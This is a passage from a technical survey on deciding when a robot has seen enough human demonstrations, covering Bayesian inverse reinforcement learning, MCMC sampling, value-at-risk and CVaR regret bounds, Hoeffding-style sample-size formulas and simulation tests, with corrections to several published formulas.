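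In the two-route example, after one detour, a proposed move from a cost of 8 to a cost of 2 has a ratio of 0.074 / 0.613, so the robot would accept it about 12% of the time. It would always accept the reverse move. The robot can calculate this ratio without adding up the probabilities of all possible rewards, which would be impractical with continuous weights.

Each step still takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood depends on optimal values, so the robot has to plan under every proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, avoids some of this work by keeping the best policy for the current reward. After a small change to the reward, it checks whether any other action has become better. If not, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise, the new best policy is usually similar, and a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning method, will find it. *Walking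 the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that needs less computation per step.

Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their grid experiments. They discarded the first 100, which still depend on the arbitrary starting point, and kept every 20th step after that, leaving 495 samples. Trinh and colleagues adjust the size of the proposed changes during the run to reach a target acceptance rate. They describe shrinking the changes when the robot accepts too many. The usual practice is to enlarge them, because smaller changes are accepted more often, so this detail is worth checking before implementing the method. They also list as a limitation that the robot has to rerun MCMC after every demonstration.

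Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps the walk needs before its samples represent the posterior grows only polynomially with the number of states. They assumed a uniform prior and a maximum reward that shrinks in proportion as states are added. The likelihood depends on β multiplied by the values, so shrinking the rewards has the same effect as lowering β. The proof therefore covers demonstrators who look noisier as the task grows, although Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward assumption is not a real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. The proof also uses the likelihood without its denominator. Trinh and colleagues cite the result in support of their sampler, but the guarantee does not carry over directly because their sampler includes the denominator and keeps the weight vector at a fixed length.

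There is some direct evidence that the sampler works on small problems. For a 16-state task, Ramachandran and Amir plotted sampled rewards for two states beside the rewards that had produced the same demonstration, and the two distributions looked very similar. This kind of test is harder to run on larger tasks, where few randomly generated rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour.

### The policy and its regret under each sample

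Ramachandran and Amir preferred the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward over the MAP policy, because the single most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

The two policies can differ even in the two-route example. Suppose the posterior probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for costs of 2, 4 and 8. The MAP policy would take the short route, because 2 is the most probable cost, and its expected regret would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The average cost is 4.4, so the detour is the better choice on average, and its expected regret is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Neither policy would pass at α = 0.95. The bound is still valid for a worse policy, but the robot may ask for demonstrations it would not have needed with a better one.

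Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the sampler already does most of the computation needed to calculate the regret under each sampled reward. It has to compute the optimal values to obtain the likelihood, so the robot can save them. If the reward is linear in the features, the robot needs to calculate its own policy's feature counts only once.

Trinh and colleagues' pseudocode requires more computation. For every sampled reward, the robot plans the best policy again and evaluates both its own policy and the random policy, which it needs to normalise regret. The random policy's feature counts never change, so with linear rewards the robot could calculate them once and reuse them after every demonstration.

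### Allowing for a limited number of samples

The simplest estimate of the α-VaR from N samples is the value at position ⌈αN⌉ in the sorted list of regrets, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 495 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 471st value. The estimate can be too low if the sample happens to contain too few of the rewards under which the robot does badly. Brown and Niekum therefore move further up the list, to a value that is at least the true α-VaR with a chosen confidence 1 − δ, usually 95%.

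To find the right position, suppose that each sampled regret independently falls below the true α-VaR with probability α. The number of samples below it then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of Nα and a standard deviation of √(Nα(1 − α)). For N = 495 and α = 0.95, these are 470.25 and 4.85. The kth value in the list is at least the true α-VaR whenever fewer than k samples fall below it. So the robot needs a k that the binomial count stays below with 95% probability. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation stays below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations with that probability. Brown and Niekum's formula is

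k = ⌈Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. Here it gives 470.25 + 7.98 − 0.5 = 477.7, which rounds up to 478. The robot reports the 478th of the 495 values as its upper bound.

The ½ adjusts for approximating a whole-number count by a continuous distribution, but it has the wrong sign in this formula. "Fewer than k" means at most k − 1, so the standard adjustment adds ½, which leads to the 479th value. Brown later replaced the approximation with the exact binomial sum, under which the 478th value gives 93.8% confidence, slightly below the stated 95%, and the 479th gives 96.2%. His pseudocode uses the inverse of the binomial distribution as the position. This also returns 478, which is correct only in a programming language that counts list positions from zero. A difference of one position out of 495 will seldom change a decision.

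The correction makes a large difference in close cases. After two detours, the probability of a cost of 2 is 0.012, so a robot with α = 0.99 should keep asking. With 495 independent samples, the simple estimate uses the 491st value, so the robot would wrongly stop if at most four samples had a cost of 2, which happens about 32% of the time. The corrected estimate uses the 494th value, so the robot would stop only if at most one sample had a cost of 2, which happens about 2% of the time.

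The method also needs at least 59 samples to bound the 0.95-VaR with 95% confidence. With fewer, even the largest regret in the list does not give that confidence. For the 0.99-VaR, the minimum is 299.

### Confidence about the reward and confidence about the sampling

The two percentages in the bound describe different kinds of uncertainty. The level α covers uncertainty about the reward, so at α = 0.95 the robot accepts a 5% probability that its regret exceeds the limit. The level 1 − δ covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples. The corrected position is the 478th of 495 samples, which is above the 96th percentile, but with 10,000 independent samples it would be the 9,536th, just above the 95th. More computing time can therefore tighten the bound slightly, but only another demonstration can reduce the 0.074 probability that red costs 2.

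Brown and Niekum summarised the result in the slides for their 2018 talk as "I'm 95% confident my performance is ε-close to optimal." This merges two separate 95% levels. The full statement is that, with 95% confidence in the sampling, the regret is at most ε under at least 95% of the posterior.

The short version is still defensible for a single check. If the model is right, the demonstrator's true reward is like one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any position when ranked by regret with the 495 sampled rewards. The probability that its regret exceeds the 478th value is at most 18 / 496, or 3.6%. The robot can therefore claim at least 96% confidence in the bound, averaged over the randomness of the sampling. This again requires independent samples, and neither confidence level accounts for a missing feature or a wrong β.

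### Correlated samples and repeated checks

MCMC samples are not independent, because each step of the walk starts from the previous one. Brown and Niekum keep only every 20th step to reduce this correlation, but some may remain. If the 495 samples carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the 478th value would exceed the true 0.95-VaR with roughly 75% confidence instead of 95%. To restore 95% confidence, the robot would have to use the 99th percentile of its list.

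A posterior with several separate peaks is a more serious problem. If the walk stays near one peak for the whole run, the sample may contain none of the rewards under which the robot would do badly. Moving a few places up the list does not help, because every value in it comes from the same peak. Several walks from different starting points can expose the problem if they produce different bounds.

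Checking after every demonstration also weakens the 95% confidence. The posterior remains valid however often the robot checks it, as the comparison with policy improvement showed, but each check draws a new sample, which could produce a bound that is too low. If the true probability of excessive regret stayed just above 5%, each check could have up to a 5% chance of wrongly letting the robot stop. The chance of this happening at least once could reach about 40% over ten independent checks and about 64% over twenty.

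In practice the effect should be milder, because when the robot stops wrongly, the true probability is usually only a little over the permitted 5%. When it is 0.074, as after one detour, a robot using 495 independent samples at α = 0.95 would stop wrongly in fewer than one in a thousand checks. A designer who wants the full 95% confidence can divide the permitted error among the checks. With up to twenty checks, each is allowed a 0.25% error probability, so the robot would use the 484th value instead of the 478th. Trinh and colleagues' pseudocode does not make this adjustment and uses the same position after every demonstration.

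### Conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. After two detours, the 0.95-VaR would be 0 even if the regret under a cost of 2 were 50 instead of 2.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average regret over the worst 1 − α of the probability distribution, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95. After two detours, about 1.16 percentage points of that 5% have a regret of 2 and the rest have none, so the CVaR is about 0.0116 × 2 / 0.05, or 0.46. If the regret under a cost of 2 were 50, the CVaR would be about 11.6.

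| Demonstrations of the detour | 0.90-VaR | 0.90-CVaR | 0.95-VaR | 0.95-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1.49 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.46 |

CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same α, so a robot that uses CVaR never stops earlier than one that uses VaR. With a limit of 1 and α = 0.90, the robot accepts the detour after one demonstration under the VaR rule and after two under the CVaR rule.

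Brown and Niekum chose VaR because it is widely known and easy to compute from samples. They note that CVaR or another risk measure could replace it in the same procedure. For a robot that lifts patients, CVaR seems better because it counts a fall as worse than a slightly uncomfortable lift, even when both exceed the limit.

CVaR is harder to estimate. With 495 samples and α = 0.95, it is an average of about 25 values, so one extreme regret can change it considerably. A position in the sorted list also no longer provides a confidence bound. The sample may be missing a very rare but enormous regret, so the robot needs to know in advance how large regret can be. Raw regret on a fixed scale has a maximum. For example, it cannot exceed 10 if the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Normalised regret has no general maximum, and a few rewards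 under which the best and random policies perform almost equally well could dominate the average.

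## What can be proved about the number of demonstrations

The Bayesian bound is only as reliable as its prior and its value of β. Other guarantees, which need neither, limit how much worse the robot can do than the demonstrator under every reward in a large class, however improbable. They also give a number of demonstrations that is certain to be enough, but this number is usually far too large to use. It looks even worse in published comparisons with the Bayesian method, partly because the two kinds of guarantee measure different things.

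### From similar feature counts to similar values

When the reward is linear in the features, the robot's loss relative to the demonstrator is

V_demo − V_robot = w · (μ_demo − μ_robot)

Abbeel and Ng use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that this product is at most the length of w times the distance between the two vectors of feature counts. If w has length 1 or less, the loss is therefore at most that distance. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, a tighter limit applies, and the loss is at most the largest gap in any single feature. Neither limit depends on the exact weights, which are unknown.

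Suppose the demonstrator takes the detour on the mud grid and the robot takes the direct route. Their feature counts are (4.10, 0) and (1, 1.71), so the distance between them is 3.54 and the largest difference in a single feature is 3.10. If the penalty for mud is 3 and the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the robot loses only 0.51. The limit of 3.10 is much higher because it must also hold for a reward of +1 for every paved cell and nothing for mud. Someone with that reward would walk up and down the pavement forever, but the demonstrator went to the goal.

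The guarantee compares the robot with the demonstrator, who may be far from optimal. A robot that performs within ε of a demonstrator with a regret of 2 may have a regret of 2 + ε.

### Estimating the demonstrator's feature counts

The robot has to estimate μ_demo by averaging over m recorded trajectories. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total in one trajectory lies between 0 and 1 / (1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded quantities, the probability that the average for one feature is wrong by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2t²(1 − γ)²m). The probability that this happens for at least one of k features is at most k times that bound.

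Abbeel and Ng allow an error of ε/2 for this estimate and another ε/2 for their algorithm, which stops when its feature counts are within ε/2 of the estimate. To keep the whole vector within a distance of ε/2, each of its k components has to be within ε / (2√k). Setting the total probability of failure to δ gives

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, limit the largest gap instead of the distance, which removes the factor k outside the logarithm. However, their analysis divides ε into three parts and lets features range from −1 to 1, so the constant is larger. With exact planning and very long trajectories, their bound is

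m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With four features, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the factor 1 / (ε(1 − γ))² is 40,000 and the logarithm is about 5.08. Abbeel and Ng's formula multiplies these by 8 and Syed and Schapire's by 18. Trinh and colleagues published the results for five thresholds:

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories by Abbeel and Ng's formula | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
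| Trajectories by Syed and Schapire's formula | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

Syed and Schapire's formula gives the smaller number only when there are more than nine features (k > 9), because 2k must exceed 18. It is slightly looser on Brown and Niekum's grid, which has eight features, although they describe it as the tighter of the two.

Both constants can be improved. Suppose the features lie between 0 and 1, and the robot picks the policy whose feature counts are closest to the estimates, measured by the largest gap in any feature. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the demonstrator's true feature count, the demonstrator's own policy has a gap of at most ε/2 from the estimates, so the chosen policy does too. The chosen policy is therefore within ε of the true feature counts. By this argument, 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough. For a threshold of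 0.1 that is 406,014, which is still far too many to ask of a person.

Most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for trajectories that vary as much as the range permits. No move fails on the mud grid, so if the demonstrator always takes the same route, one trajectory gives the exact feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's formula still gives about 175,000 trajectories for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Their own experiment on the 128 by 128 grid had 64 features and γ = 0.99, so values could not exceed 100. Even for a tolerance of 10, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories, but the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few.

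### Using the formulas to decide when to stop

A robot could use either formula as a stopping rule, but it would stop after the same number of trajectories whatever they contained. The same inequality also gives a rule that responds to the data. After m trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every feature count is at most

1 / (1 − γ) · √(log(2k/δ) / (2m))

The robot can add this sampling error to the largest gap between its own feature counts and the recorded average, and stop when the sum is below ε. With four features, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error alone is 3.2 after 100 trajectories and 0.32 after 10,000. A robot that checks repeatedly also has to divide δ among the checks.

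The guarantees also assume that the reward is exactly linear in the features. If it isn't, more data cannot remove the resulting error. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, an error of ε_R in the reward at each step adds 2ε_R / (1 − γ) to the bound on the loss. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 adds 0.4, so the theorem cannot guarantee a loss below 0.4 with any number of demonstrations.

The robot also has to know the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire outline a version without this assumption. The robot estimates transitions for the states and actions that the demonstrator visits often, and treats everything else as a dead end. The number of trajectories then grows as |S|³|A| / (8ε³), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 25 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 7.8 million, leaving out logarithms and an unspecified constant.

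### When the designers know which features are good

Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the robot do worst relative to the demonstrator. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so designers must define each feature so that more of it is better. The robot's value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v* − ε, where v* is the robot's margin over the demonstrator when both players play optimally. This margin is never negative, and it is positive if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

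Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One simulated demonstrator drove at the slowest speed, tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had the same collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

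The algorithm also works with no demonstrations, by looking for the policy with the best value under the worst permitted weights. In the simulator, this policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. Zero demonstrations can therefore be enough if the user only wants the best worst-case value. This does not bound regret, because a user who cared mostly about speed might have preferred a much faster policy. If the designers are unsure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Doing so for every feature makes v* zero, and the robot again only matches the demonstrator.

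### Why the comparison with the Bayesian method is uneven

The ε in both formulas is a difference in raw value, but Trinh and colleagues present the numbers in the table as the demonstrations needed to reach each threshold on normalised regret. They conclude that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations. A normalised regret of 0.1 equals a raw regret of 0.1 only if the best and random policies differ in value by 1. If they differ by 5, the raw threshold is 0.5, and Abbeel and Ng's number drops from 1,624,056 to 64,963. If they differ by 0.5, it rises to about 6.5 million.

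The number of trajectories needed also depends on the scale of the weights. Trinh and colleagues use weight vectors of length 1, which Abbeel and Ng's proof covers. Syed and Schapire require the weights to sum to 1, but the absolute values of four weights in a vector of length 1 can sum to 2. To cover a vector like that, the designers would have to halve ε, which would quadruple the number of trajectories.

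The word "demonstration" also has two meanings here. In Trinh and colleagues' grid experiments, a demonstration is one action in one state, whereas the formulas count whole trajectories. With γ = 0.95, a trajectory must last about 104 steps for the part cut off to change any feature count by less than 0.1. At that length, 1.62 million trajectories contain about 169 million actions, so in this respect the table understates the difference. But Trinh and colleagues first tested their bounds on a 5 by 5 grid, where a demonstrator could give the robot a complete optimal policy by showing the best action in each of the 25 states. The difference therefore reflects the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality more than the efficiency of the Bayesian method.

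The guarantees would differ even if they were in the same units. A Hoeffding-style guarantee holds for every reward separately, so whatever the demonstrator wants, the probability that the recorded trajectories mislead the robot is at most δ. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the rewards in the prior.

In the example of the two routes, suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.04 to a red penalty of 2, 0.36 to a penalty of 4 and 0.60 to a penalty of 8. A robot with α = 0.95 would accept the detour before seeing any demonstration, because the detour's regret exceeds the limit of 1 with a probability of only 0.04. Across many tasks drawn from this prior, the robot would be wrong 4% of the time, but for a user whose red penalty is 2, it would falsely declare sufficiency every time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the designers chose the prior and whom the errors affect.

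### A worst-case bound from recorded demonstrations

Brown and Niekum wanted a simple baseline for their Bayesian bound, so they calculated the worst-case loss directly from the demonstrations. Their worst-case feature-count bound is the largest gap, across all features, between the average feature count in the demonstrations and that of the robot's policy. This is the worst case because, if the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, the worst reward puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap. The result is an upper bound on regret only if the demonstrator is optimal and the average from the demonstrations is accurate. Calculating it also requires whole trajectories, while the Bayesian method can use isolated actions.

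The baseline performed badly in a driving simulation. Brown and Niekum gave the robot one demonstration, 100 steps of driving that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random, and calculated both bounds for three policies. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | Bayesian bound (0.95-VaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
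| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last. The car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, so the largest gap comes from the safe policy's preference for the right lane. The corresponding reward penalises that lane heavily and ignores collisions. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the difference in lane use is real. A robot using this bound as a stopping rule might never accept the safe policy. The Bayesian bound ranks all three policies correctly because it also depends on the demonstrator's actions when another car was close.

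Brown and Niekum also turned Syed and Schapire's formula round, to find the loss that it guarantees after m demonstrations:

ε = 3 / (1 − γ) · √(2/m · log(2k/δ))

They compared this formula with their own Bayesian bound on regret across 200 random grids. With one demonstration, their bound averaged 0.94. They reported that the formula gives 142.59 with the same amount of data and needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

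These figures do not follow from the stated settings. With eight features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a regret bound of about 102 after one demonstration and 0.94 after about 11,800. The published numbers fit γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, so Brown and Niekum probably used a different discount factor and entered the 95% confidence level where the formula requires the 5% error probability. The correction roughly halves the number of demonstrations required but hardly affects their argument, since 11,800 is still far more than anyone would give a robot for a grid task. Regret on these grids cannot exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative until the robot has seen 104 demonstrations.

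### Guarantees for copying actions

A robot that copies actions can have a guarantee without features or a model of the environment. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| candidates. The robot picks any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. If a candidate departs from the demonstrator at some point in more than a fraction η of trajectories, it agrees with all m recorded trajectories with a probability of at most (1 − η)^m. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot avoids every such candidate if

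m ≥ log(|Π|/δ) / η

The robot and the demonstrator behave identically until the first departure. The robot can therefore lose value only in a fraction η of trajectories, and in each of these it loses at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards.

On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, there are 4²⁵ such policies. With γ = 0.95 and the earlier limits on features and weights, the possible totals span at most 20, so keeping the loss below 0.1 requires η = 0.005. At δ = 0.05, this takes 7,531 trajectories, less than 1/200 of Abbeel and Ng's number for four features. Halving the permitted loss doubles the number of trajectories but quadruples the Hoeffding-style numbers.

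Task length matters here only through the range of totals and the number of candidates. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) attributes results of this kind to Foster, Block and Misra, who showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning does not necessarily need more trajectories for longer tasks if the total cost stays bounded. Goel et al. also cite 2020 work by Rajaraman and colleagues on the statistical limits of imitation.

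The formula is of little use for large neural networks. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 22 million. The robot can avoid this factor by testing one fixed policy on fresh demonstrations. If the policy predicts every action correctly in 598 new trajectories, the robot can be 95% confident that it would depart from the demonstrator in fewer than 0.5% of trajectories. This is a usable stopping rule that needs no prior over rewards. However, a robot that changes its policy after a mistake and starts a new test gets another chance to pass by luck. The rule also requires a deterministic demonstrator, because even a perfect copy of someone who varies their actions will sometimes predict the wrong one.

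### Recovering the rewards that fit

The guarantee for copying no longer applies if the environment changes. The agent can instead estimate the set of all rewards that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, then use that set to plan in the new environment.

If the agent has to learn from queries to a simulator, the number it needs to estimate this set grows at least as fast as

H³|S||A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

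where H is the number of steps in the task. Querying all states and actions equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. For 25 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 2.2 billion, before an unspecified constant. The agent also has to learn how the environment works, which the feature-count formulas take as known, so this number is not comparable with a number of demonstrations.

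Finding a single suitable reward takes much less data. If the agent knows the demonstrator's full optimal policy, a number of samples proportional to |S|² log(|S||A|) is enough to find a reward that makes that policy optimal.

Neither result provides a stopping rule for demonstrations. A single suitable reward may be the wrong one, and even the exact set can contain very different rewards. On the mud grid, it includes every penalty for mud above about 1.81. To declare sufficiency, the agent would still have to find a policy that does well under all the rewards in the set, in the environment where it will work.

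### Halting where the demonstrations do not settle the action

Goel and colleagues let the agent stop in the middle of a task instead. Their agent has demonstrations from a training environment that include actions, and recordings of the same demonstrator in a new environment that show only the states. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where the cars went but not how the drivers turned the wheel. If the two environments have no states in common, the agent cannot learn what to do in the new one, even from unlimited training data. The agent must therefore rarely halt in the training environment and, in the new one, have low regret relative to the demonstrator up to the point where it halts.

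When the demonstrator is deterministic, the agent keeps every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It follows one of these policies, uses a small group of the others as validators, and halts as soon as any validator disagrees with the policy it is following. For example, a robot trained on pavement and mud would halt at a patch of ice if the chosen policy would take it across and a validator would take it around.

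A small group is enough by symmetry. If the agent draws K validators and one challenger independently from the same distribution over candidates, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1 / (K + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory then shows that there is a way of drawing groups for which this bound holds against every candidate, including the demonstrator's actual policy. With groups of 20, the agent would halt too late in at most 5% of the state-only recordings on average.

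The resulting guarantee still needs a lot of data. Suppose a task has 25 states and four actions, and the agent has 100,000 demonstrations with actions and 100,000 state-only recordings. If the tolerance η in the theorem is 0.1, the agent can be 95% confident that it halts in at most 9.8% of training runs and that its regret before halting is at most 35% of the maximum total cost. When demonstrators vary their actions, the agent adds up the differences between each validator's action probabilities and its own, and halts when the total for any validator passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations with actions must then grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for a task with a single step.

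An agent that always halts immediately has no regret, so halting does not show that the demonstrations are sufficient. The agent could test this by applying its halting rule to new state-only recordings and counting how often it would have stopped. Frequent halts would show that it needs more demonstrations, and in which states. If it rarely halted, that would be some evidence of sufficiency but not proof, because the agent's own actions can lead it to states that the demonstrator never visits. Goel and colleagues bound the halting rate in a new environment only when that environment is sufficiently similar to the training environment.

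They tested the approach on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 state-only recordings in wind, and repeated the experiment 20 times. When the agent halted, the demonstrator took over. At a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over in still air but did so in wind. Raising the threshold made handovers in wind rarer and brought the cost closer to that of a cloned policy that never halts. To make the computation feasible, they replaced the method in their proofs with a heuristic that picks three validators from a Bayesian posterior over policies, so their guarantees do not cover the agent they tested.

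## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, an experimenter can check the agent's bound against the true regret. The experimenter chooses a reward, computes the best policy for it and generates demonstrations from that policy. The agent receives the demonstrations but not the reward, and it produces its own policy and an upper bound on that policy's regret. The experimenter then calculates the policy's regret under the hidden reward, compares it with the bound, and repeats the procedure in many random environments.

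Accuracy is the proportion of environments in which the bound is at least as high as the true regret. Regret on Brown and Niekum's grids cannot exceed 10, so an agent that always reported a bound of 10 would be perfectly accurate but would never stop asking for demonstrations. Experimenters therefore also measure the bound error, the difference between the bound and the true regret. Brown and Niekum subtract the true regret from the bound, so a negative error means the bound was too low. Trinh and colleagues take the absolute value, so a bound that is 0.1 too low counts the same as one that is 0.1 too high.

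### The accuracy that theory predicts

Much of the accuracy in these tests follows from their design. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) gives the general result. If an unknown quantity is drawn from the agent's prior, the data come from the agent's assumed likelihood, and the agent calculates the posterior exactly, then a range with 95% posterior probability contains the quantity in 95% of repetitions. Brown and Niekum draw the true weights uniformly, and their agent starts from a uniform prior over the same weights. If its sampler works, its 0.95-VaR should therefore be high enough in at least 95% of grids. Their allowance for sampling error raises this to about 96% with 495 samples.

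Measuring accuracy therefore mainly tests whether the agent computes its posterior correctly. Researchers in other fields use the same check. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), for example, tests a neural estimator by counting how often its intervals contain the true parameters.

The check can expose faults in methods for inferring rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on 100 random 8 by 8 grids. Their method, QVIRL, fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, and its intervals were about as well calibrated as those of the MCMC sampler from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The 90% intervals from an older fitting method, AVRIL, contained the truth less than 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues explain that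 AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of each action's value, which makes its posterior over rewards much too narrow. An agent that computed its regret bound from such a posterior would tend to stop too early.

The predicted accuracy also requires that the agent's policy depend on the hidden reward only through the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum broke this condition in a separate test by taking the truly optimal policy for each grid and replacing its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the 0.90- and 0.95-VaR bounds became less accurate as the number of changed cells rose. This is expected because the changes are mistakes specifically under the true reward, so the true regret tends to be higher than the regret under other plausible rewards. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were accurate more than 95% of the time, even with 64 changed cells.

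### Two hundred random grids

Brown and Niekum used 200 grids, each with 9 by 9 cells and eight types of terrain. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The simulated demonstrator was optimal, and each demonstration was a 100-step trajectory from one of nine starting cells, taken in turn. Brown and Niekum averaged the true regret over all nine starting cells, including those from which the agent had seen no demonstration.

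The following table gives their average bounds for policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 100% |

An accuracy of 98% corresponds to four misses in 200 grids, which is consistent with the prediction of at least 96% but also compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%. Zero misses in 200 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, so 200 grids are too few to confirm that the 0.99-VaR bound is right 99% of the time. The 0.99-VaR bound is more cautious than the 0.95-VaR bound but only 16% to 22% higher here.

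What the numbers measure is somewhat unclear. Brown and Niekum present them as bounds in the table but describe them as average bound errors in the text. If they are errors, the average bounds are higher than these numbers by the average true regret.

How tight a bound of 0.94 is depends on the gap between the best policy and a random one on these grids. With eight weights drawn uniformly and scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the highest weight averages about 0.25. At γ = 0.9, even an agent that stayed on the best terrain forever would therefore collect only about 2.5 on average. A random policy averages zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the gap is at most about 2.5 on average. The 0.95-VaR bound is at least 37% of that gap after one demonstration, about 10% after five and about 5% after nine. One demonstration is enough to rule out the worst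 outcomes, but a user with a strict limit on regret would need several.

Brown and Niekum ran the same experiment with the MAP policy. The Bayesian bounds were again highly accurate, and their error levelled off after a few demonstrations. The worst-case feature-count bound was never too low, but it was much looser.

Trinh and colleagues repeated the check for normalised regret on 5 by 5 grids, with α set to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The bound was at least as high as the true normalised regret on almost every grid. Both approached zero as demonstrations accumulated, as expected with only 25 states to demonstrate. Using 1,000 sampled rewards instead of 500 barely improved the results.

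### Ranking three ways of driving

Brown and Niekum's driving test checked whether the bound would rank three existing policies in the obvious order of safety, so they didn't have to invent a "true" reward for driving. The road had three lanes with space to drive off-road on either side, and the reward could depend on the car's lane and on whether it was in a collision. The comparison with the worst-case bound showed that the Bayesian bound needed only one safe demonstration to rank the policies correctly.

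The agent estimated action values by Q-learning, which uses trial and error in the simulator, so the bound remained useful without exact planning. The correct ranking could help a user choose among the three policies, but not decide where to set ε, which a stopping rule also requires. The bound for the policy that ignored other cars was 1.09, only 0.24 above the safe policy's, so a user would accept only the safe policy with ε at 1 but both with ε at 1.2. The bounds are also averages over 20 runs, so the order may have been wrong in some of them.

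### From a bound to a verdict

Experimenters testing a stopping rule have to judge the agent's decisions to stop or continue as well as its bounds. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) had already treated sufficiency as a yes-or-no question of whether the α-VaR of the regret is below ε.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a similar question for an agent that must infer a hidden constraint, such as an area it must not enter. The inferred constraint must, with a chosen probability, be at least as strict as the true one, and the best policy that obeys it must still earn enough reward. With few demonstrations, the agent can be confident only in a very strict constraint, which may prevent it from doing the task well. More demonstrations allow it to relax the constraint while remaining confident.

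For a hidden reward, the experimenter can compare each verdict with the true regret. If the agent says it has enough demonstrations, it has either made a correct declaration (a true positive, TP) or a false one (a false positive, FP). If it asks for more, the request is either justified (a true negative, TN) or unnecessary because the policy was already good enough (a false negative, FN). Trinh and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers:

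F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect agent scores 1. A false declaration of sufficiency lowers the score as much as an unnecessary request for another demonstration, although the false declaration results in the use of a bad policy and the unnecessary request wastes a little of the demonstrator's time. The two agents below have the same score.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct declarations | 95 | 95 |
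| False declarations | 10 | 0 |
| Unnecessary requests | 0 | 10 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

About 9.5% of agent A's declarations are false and none of agent B's are, so a hospital would have good reason to prefer B.

The formula also leaves out justified requests. Agent A's F1 is 0.95 whether it made false declarations on all ten of the occasions when its policy was inadequate or on only 1% of 1,000 such occasions. A reader who wants to know the risk of a false declaration therefore needs the four counts.

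### Two rules that do not estimate regret

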